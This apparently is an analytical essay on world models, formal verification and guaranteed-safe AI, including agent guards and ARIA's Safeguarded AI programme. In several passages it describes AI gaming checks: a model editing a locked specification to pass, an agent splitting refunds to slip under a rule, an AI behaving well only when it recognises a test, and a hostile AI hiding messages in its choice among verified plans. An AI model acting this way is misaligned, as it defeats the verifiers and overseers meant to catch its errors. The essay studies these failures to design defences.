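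Taken literally, "model-free" also fits badly with what newer systems can do. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that in 2023, text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters failed completely at the box task. As its title indicates, entity tracking has since emerged in models with fewer than a billion parameters and exceeds human performance. Developers working with an AI coding assistant built the second-best tool in the 2026 competition for verifying neural networks, and it is hard to see how an assistant could help with such a project without representing what the program does. The theorems about capable agents support the same conclusion, since success at long tasks requires some knowledge of how the world changes. *From Tokens to States* (2026) goes further and treats language models as a special case of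 world models, citing evidence that Llama 2 represents places and dates internally.

The argument about general intelligence therefore needs a premise other than the absence of a world model. General intelligence is supposed to require an accurate world model, and if language models have partial ones that improve with better training and larger networks, the question is how accurate these can become. The lack of an explicit model does not settle that question. The taxi and planet experiments give reason to doubt that good prediction alone is enough, but no reason to think that the improvement has stopped.

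### Existence, accuracy and inspection

The dispute over whether language models have world models combines questions about existence, accuracy and inspection:

- **Existence:** does the network contain a representation of the world that affects its output? For Othello the answer is yes, and for current language models it is very probably yes for many subjects.
- **Accuracy:** does that representation stay correct in situations unlike the training data? The shortest-path network's did not survive a few forced turns. The random-walk network's was better but still incoherent.
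- **Inspection:** can an assessor read the representation well enough to find its errors? Probes can do this for a board of 64 squares, where researchers know the right answer for each square. For a general language model, nobody has a complete list of what to look for.

The existence of an implicit world model provides almost no assurance by itself. A probe could read 91% of intersections from the shortest-path network, which would have looked like good evidence of a map, yet the routes still failed after a detour. An assurance case that relies on a language model needs accuracy in every situation the claim covers, and inspection or extensive testing to justify belief in that accuracy. The evidence so far supports neither the accuracy nor the belief in it at the level critical systems require. Bloomfield and Rushby's practical conclusion still holds on this point, even though "model-free"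 is too strong.

An assurance case can also avoid all three questions by checking the language model's output. The check still needs its own explicit model, but it does not depend on how the language model arrived at its answer.

### How a checker and a language model work together

Developers often use further training to build protections into a language model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these protections can help, but see no way to assure them and prefer checks outside the model. The protections depend on the same internal representations as the answers they are supposed to control. Formal checks are the most rigorous of the outside checks.

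Suppose engineers want a program that calculates the smallest safe gap between two cars, using the earlier example with a one-second delay and braking at 8 m/s². The procedure works as follows:

1. The engineers describe in English what the program must do.
2. The language model translates this into a formal statement: for every follower speed v and leader speed u from 0 to 40 m/s, the answer must be at least v + v²/16 − u²/16, and never negative. This step is called automated formalisation.
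3. The language model writes a program. Its first attempt simply returns v + v²/16 − u²/16.
4. A checker tries to prove that the program satisfies the statement. It fails and returns a counterexample: with v = 10 and u = 20, the answer is −8.75 m.
5. The language model receives the counterexample and tries again. Its new program returns zero whenever the formula gives a negative number.
6. The checker accepts the program for every pair of speeds in the range, not only for those that somebody tested.

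The method has limits even when the checker makes no mistakes. A checker can only analyse the kinds of design that its makers allowed for. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ, which an aerodynamic simulator might not be able to analyse. Some outputs, such as a negotiation strategy, have no reliable method of analysis.

The language model must also be unable to change the formal statement after a failure. Otherwise, in the example, it could satisfy the checker by deleting the words "never negative". Engineers therefore have to approve and lock the statement before the attempts begin.

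### Proofs in mathematics and code

Mathematics suits this approach best. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof with a small, well-tested core. If a language model proposes a bad proof, it does no harm because Lean rejects it. The company Harmonic reported in July 2025 that its system Aristotle had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. This is a vendor's claim, but it is unusually easy to verify because anyone who has the proofs can run the checker again.

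People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. For an Olympiad problem this may mean checking a few lines, but for software it can be much harder. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

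On VERINA, a benchmark of programming tasks in Lean that Zhe Ye and colleagues published in 2025, the best general-purpose language model wrote a sound and complete specification for only about half of the tasks. It proved its programs correct at the first attempt in fewer than one in 20 cases. Newer models probably do better at both. The checker reports a failed proof, so the developers only lose some time, but it may report success when the specification is wrong.

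### Checking statements in ordinary text

Companies also apply automated reasoning to answers in plain English. Say an employer's policy gives parental leave to staff with at least 12 months' service. Someone first translates this into a rule:

eligible ↔ months ≥ 12

An employee with eight months' service asks about leave, and a chatbot replies that she is eligible. A language model translates the question and the answer into "months = 8" and "eligible = true". A solver finds that these values contradict the eligibility rule, and the chatbot has to produce another answer.

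Amazon has sold a check of this kind since August 2025 and advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is the vendor's own best-case figure. Accuracy is the wrong measure for assurance, because if 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a check that approves every answer is 99% accurate. A buyer needs to find out what share of wrong answers the check approves when it is used with the buyer's own policies and customers' questions.

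The solver compares an answer only with the rules and facts it receives. If the employee actually has 18 months' service but the translation records eight, the solver will reject a correct answer. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a more ambitious version in which the language model gives its answer as the conclusion of a formal proof, with its reasons as the premises. The checker then has to confirm that the conclusion follows and that the premises are true. A solver is well suited to the first task, but for the second the checker has to look facts up, perhaps in an encyclopedia, and it may misread them. If it wrongly accepts the premise that two drugs are safe together, it could approve a valid argument for a fatal prescription. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect only limited assurance from such a checker, based on the hope that it and the language model rarely fail on the same question.

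A looser alternative is to have the language model criticise and improve its own output. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a procedure of this kind for extracting data on materials from scientific papers. About 90% of the extracted items were right, which may be good enough for a first draft of a database. Self-criticism is not a formal check, because nothing outside the language model determines what counts as correct.

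### Rules for an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that can act through other software, for instance by sending emails or making payments. Each action is a tool call, a structured request with a name and some values, such as "refund, customer 1182, £400". A guard can check every call against rules written in logic before the software carries it out. Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for permissions, allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it.

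Conventional software can build the whole local model for such a guard, because the amount and the customer's number are part of the request and the customer's past refunds are in a database. This is an important advantage over a guard in a car, which relies on estimates from camera images. The advantage disappears when a rule depends on meaning. Enforcing "Do not send confidential information" requires judging what is confidential, and a learned component may have to do that. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly note that a guard may be unable to tell whether a request to rewrite a text comes from someone improving their English or from a plagiarist.

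Engineers must also make sure that every payment passes through the guard and that the agent cannot supply the facts the guard relies on. If a refund needs a manager's approval, the guard should check for it in a record that only managers can change, rather than accept the agent's statement that a manager agreed.

Even then, the rules themselves can be wrong. Suppose a shop's policy is: "A customer may not receive more than £500 in refunds without a manager's approval." A language model translates it as

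x > 500 → approved

where x is the amount of the refund. This looks right, and it works for a single refund of £600. But the policy limits the total that a customer receives. If t is the amount already refunded, the rule should be

t + x > 500 → approved

An agent now makes two refunds of £400 to the same customer, without approval:

| Refund | Already refunded (t) | Rule as translated | Rule as intended |
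|---|---|---|---|
| First, £400 | £0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Second, £400 | £400 | Allowed | Forbidden |

The guard approves both payments, and the customer receives £800. The solver made no error, and engineers could prove that no payment ever breaks the translated rule. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the system meets its specification but fails its requirement.

Retrying makes this kind of error more dangerous. Suppose the agent requests a single refund of £800, and the guard rejects it with the explanation that x is greater than 500. When the agent tries again, splitting the payment is an obvious way to satisfy the rule. The same loop that helps a language model correct its programs can therefore lead an agent to requests that satisfy the formal rule but violate the policy, without any intention to cheat. A test with randomly chosen refunds might never reveal how likely this is.

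Engineers can check for such mistakes before they use the rule. They can have it translated back into English without showing the translator the original. A manager who reads "Any single refund above £500 needs approval" might then notice the word "single". Engineers can also obtain a second translation of the original into logic and use a solver to search for a case in which the two disagree. Here the solver could return t = 400 and x = 400, and a manager who knows no logic can decide whether that payment should go through. But the solver won't reveal a mistake that both translations share, and two language models trained on similar text may well misread the same sentence.

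The shop's staff can add their own test cases, including repeated refunds. These may also expose questions that the English policy leaves open. The policy does not specify whether the £500 limit applies to one order, one year or the customer's whole history, and no translation can be correct until the shop decides.

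## Guaranteed safe AI and the attempt to model the world at large

A guard that checks refunds needs little more than one customer's history. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a similar check for AI systems whose actions could affect almost anything. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Sanjit Seshia. Seshia also helped to set out the Verified AI programme.

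"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" questions whether testing can give enough confidence in very capable AI. It notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. The paper draws a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

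### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI itself:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that determines how well the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

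In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model corresponds to W and the safety specification to R, because it describes effects in the world.

Formally, a policy π chooses the AI's actions from everything it has observed and done. For each state and action, the world model m returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification gives each pair of policy and model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier calculates or estimates this value, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. For a power grid, ψ could be the probability of a year without a blackout, and the permitted range could be 0.999 to 1.

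The model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties, which economists call Knightian, have no trustworthy probability. Engineers may know from long records that a generator fails on about one day in 500. If they have no such figure for sabotage, the model can allow any daily probability up to, say, one in 1,000, and the verifier has to use the worst case in that range.

The guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the computer does more work. It always holds relative to the world model. The model should therefore cover every future effect that matters to the specification, if feasible as a safe approximation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

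| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
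| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic that relies on neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people audit | Search that also uses the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would eventually cover every input |
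| 7 | – | Everything people might want in any context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* holds that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator is only as reliable as the simulator. A single system can also combine levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its users.

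### An electricity grid, from model to certificate

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas. Its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) names balancing electricity grids as a possible application. An example of a small island grid, with invented numbers, shows what this could involve.

The grid runs at 50 Hz. The rotating machines in its power stations store energy, and when a generator fails, the others slow down and the frequency drops. Every five minutes, an AI proposes which generators to run. The check has four parts:

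1. **World model.** The frequency starts at 49.8 Hz or more. The largest generator, which supplies L megawatts, may fail at any moment, and demand may jump by up to 20 MW at the same time. Batteries take up to one second to respond. The remaining machines store E megajoules at 50 Hz, and their stored energy is proportional to the square of the frequency.
2. **Specification.** The frequency must never fall below 49 Hz.
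3. **Verification.** Between 49.8 and 49 Hz, the machines can release E × (49.8² − 49²)/50², or about 0.0316E megajoules. In the worst case they have to cover a shortfall of L + 20 MW for one second. The plan is safe in the model if L + 20 ≤ 0.0316E and the batteries can supply at least L + 20 MW afterwards.
4. **Certificate.** The verifier records L, E, the battery capacity and the two inequalities, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

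Suppose the first plan has L = 100, E = 4,000 and 130 MW of batteries. The shortfall of 120 MW is below the limit of 126, so the plan passes. A cheaper plan replaces some gas turbines with wind turbines, which usually add nothing to the stored energy. E falls to 3,000 and the limit to 95, so the frequency could drop to about 48.8 Hz. The verifier rejects this plan and returns the case in which it fails.

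Nobody needs to understand how the AI found either plan. The model also doesn't need to include the reasons people switch on their kettles, since the 20 MW allowance applies whatever the reason. But a plan that disconnects half the island in advance would also keep the frequency above 49 Hz, and an AI that minimises fuel costs might well propose it. The specification therefore also needs a rule about supplying customers.

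The model can also be wrong, for example if one fault disconnects two generators. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A year contains 105,120 five-minute steps. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 99.97% for a day but only 90% for a year. Raising it to 99% for a year requires an ε of about 10⁻⁷. To demonstrate an ε that small by observation alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30 million steps, or 285 years, without a departure from the model.

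If a neural network controls the grid continuously, engineers may not be able to write a proof by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann suggests neural certificates for such cases. These build on Lyapunov functions, quantities that fall as a system approaches its target. For a grid with frequency f and a target of 50 Hz, one candidate is V = (f − 50)². If the controller at least halves the deviation every second, V falls to a quarter of its value or less, and the frequency returns towards 50 Hz. For a larger grid, a second neural network could propose V, and the verifier would only have to check that V falls as required, which is much easier than finding V.

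### Biology, people and the definition of harm

A grid is a favourable case for modelling because engineers know its physics and can list the main dangers. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the most serious AI threats are far harder to model. As an example of what verification does today, he describes the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, for which engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the verification did not cover the rest.

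One proposed application is to check whether a DNA sequence could be used to cause harm. Dickson thinks that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed initial data about the body. Hatfield-Dodds, the developer of a widely used software testing tool, argues more generally in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that the framework only moves the problem to the fit between model and world, an objection close to Smith's.

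*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be sound without being exact. It proposes showing that a virus cannot infect people by checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus passes. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a safe approximation.

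This removes the need to simulate a body, but it still requires reliable prediction of how proteins interact. A virus would pass the check if the prediction tool missed the one pair of proteins that lets it in. The claim is also narrower than "this sequence is harmless", because a sequence could do harm in other ways, such as by inserting into a person's DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That seems much more achievable, but it would not protect against unlisted pathogens.

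Human behaviour presents a similar choice, and Dalrymple and colleagues would let the model allow a range of behaviour for each person instead of predicting what that person will do. This works for the grid because thousands of households together rarely change their demand by more than a known amount. For a chatbot, a range wide enough to include everything a reader might do with an answer would make almost every answer count as unsafe. The reply to critics concedes that chatbots are a poor fit. A commenter on the reply asks how anyone would build the sound approximation of human psychology that a guarantee against manipulation would need.

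Even a perfect model of the world would not settle what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition based on causal models, in which an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level and another available action would have led to a better one. Suppose an AI cuts power to a hospital to prevent a regional blackout, when cutting power to a factory would have worked too. The patients' outcome scores 0.6, and would have scored 0.9 if the factory had lost power instead. The AI harmed them if the default is 0.9, but not if it is 0.5 because outages are common there. The definition is precise, but people can still disagree about the default and the scores, and its proponents call it a starting point.

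### What the replies establish

Another response to doubts about the world model is to use several models at once. Suppose experts give 90% weight to a model in which a plan fails with probability 10⁻⁶, 9% to one with 10⁻⁴ and 1% to one with 10⁻². The average failure probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and nearly all of it comes from the least likely model, as in Strigini's example of a doubtful analysis. A verifier whose bound must hold under every model would use 10⁻² instead. Unlike 10⁻⁶, both figures allow for the possibility that the favoured model is wrong, but neither accounts for a danger that all three models omit.

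Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, where nobody can audit it. Their point that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world is stronger, because an explicit model at least lets other people challenge those assumptions.

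Proponents can also make the guarantee less demanding. The verifier might check only that a backup controller could still take over after the next few steps, as in the Simplex architecture. This shortens the period the model has to predict, but it requires a safe state to return to. A grid operator has one if it can switch to a cautious plan, but there is none once a recipe for a weapon has been published, because it cannot be recalled.

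A hostile AI might also hide information in its choice among safe plans. If 1,024 plans pass the check, its choice can carry ten bits, and many such choices could carry a message. The reply to critics suggests that the verifier require a proof that only one solution exists. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

Dickson's last objection is that someone who receives a proof about a machine cannot easily tell whether the proof describes the machine in front of them. Checking is even harder when the machine is a chatbot on a distant server. Proponents would use cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware to link the proof to the machine. That could work, but people would then have to trust the hardware and whoever inspected it, as well as the proof.

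Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on the reply, complains that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to show that the method is feasible, but cite the risks of general AI to show that it is important. The reply does connect the two by arguing that verified power grids and computer networks would limit the damage an unverified AI could do. This is a good reason to build them, but they would not make the AI itself safe.

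Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative", in line with their view that learned components cannot be strongly assured. Their objection applies best to attempts to prove properties of the AI itself. A verifier that checks each output before anyone acts on it is closer to the guards they recommend. The main difference is the size of the model the verifier needs, which is small for an island grid and enormous for an AI that gives medical advice to the public.

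### Learned world models with error bounds

Proponents expect AI to help with the modelling. Language models could draft a world model as a program and search for cases that expose its mistakes, while experts audit the result. A neural network could also learn the world model from data, but verification would then require a bound on the error in the model's predictions.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how verification can allow for such errors. Engineers replace the real system with a simpler abstract model and prove a property adjusted for the model's error. If the abstract model of the grid can be wrong by 0.1 Hz, they must prove that the predicted frequency stays above 49.1 Hz. According to the paper, this approach tends to be computationally demanding, because algorithms either take a long time to find a small abstract model or quickly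 produce a very large one.

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) first uses a neural network to compress the system. One of its case studies reduces six variables to two. With 100 steps per variable, that would cut the number of cells from a trillion to 10,000. The method enlarges each predicted region to allow for errors, so that the region always contains the true next state. It then sorts the states into those guaranteed to meet the requirement, those that can never meet it and those it cannot decide. A less accurate model generally leaves more states undecided.

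The error can also be in the probabilities. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* builds an abstract model with a range for each probability and uses a model checker to analyze the worst case within those ranges.

Such bounds are hardest to maintain when an AI enters unfamiliar surroundings. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has learned mainly in one corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the route is safe because the training data contained no forklifts there. Delgrange wants the robot to update its error estimates as it collects data, and the verifier not to certify the shortcut until there is enough of it. The paper, a research agenda, cites earlier work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error,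 but describes current estimates as conservative and often static.

*Reduced-Order Models* (2026) compares learned world models with the compressed simulations that engineers have used for much longer. The older methods can provide an error bound in advance and a defined limit on extrapolation. Developers of learned models often rely instead on how much several networks disagree. The disagreement tends to be larger where the errors are larger, but it doesn't guarantee a bound on them. Five networks trained on the same recordings could all wrongly predict that the shortcut is free of forklifts.

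### What happened to ARIA's programme

ARIA backed its programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. It originally planned a platform for world models and proofs, a machine-learning strand, and a demonstration in a critical physical setting. The AI in the demonstration would have worked behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against a world model. According to Ammann, the original thesis also included building a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

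In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting teams for the second phase of the machine-learning strand. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected nobody, because he had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the teams were supposed to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million earmarked for this work to the tools.

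ARIA later also dropped the planned second call for physical applications. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper gives no protection against openly available AI that people run without one. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

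Her revised thesis focuses on open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models, specifications and proofs. People would mainly audit the specifications and assumptions, since a proof checker can catch errors in the proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity. HACMS, an earlier American programme, showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter, but the proofs took a great deal of human work. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A funding call that closed in July 2026 sought teams to build verified components and others to attack them.

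ARIA does not cite a failed attempt to model a grid or any other physical system among its reasons for changing plan, so the change is weak evidence that such models are infeasible. But the agency cancelled the call that would have tested the idea most directly. Some first-phase projects continue, including one that has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, and the revised thesis still lists energy systems among possible later applications.

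Cybersecurity is an easier test of the framework because much of a firewall's environment consists of messages with a precisely defined format. Building a verified firewall would test whether AI can make proofs practical for important software, but it would provide little evidence about whether anyone can write a sound model of a biological virus or of a person's response to advice.

### Safety cases at frontier laboratories

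The laboratories that develop the most capable AI models generally take a different approach. Under frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, precautions depend on what a model can do, and developers rely on tests and on people who try to provoke harmful behaviour. A safety case might argue that a model cannot help an amateur make a weapon because the model failed every relevant test. This safety case would not need an explicit world model, so it would be at level 0 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. Its conclusion would still depend on assumptions about the world, such as how much help an amateur needs, and assessors would have to judge these assumptions without a model to calculate their consequences.
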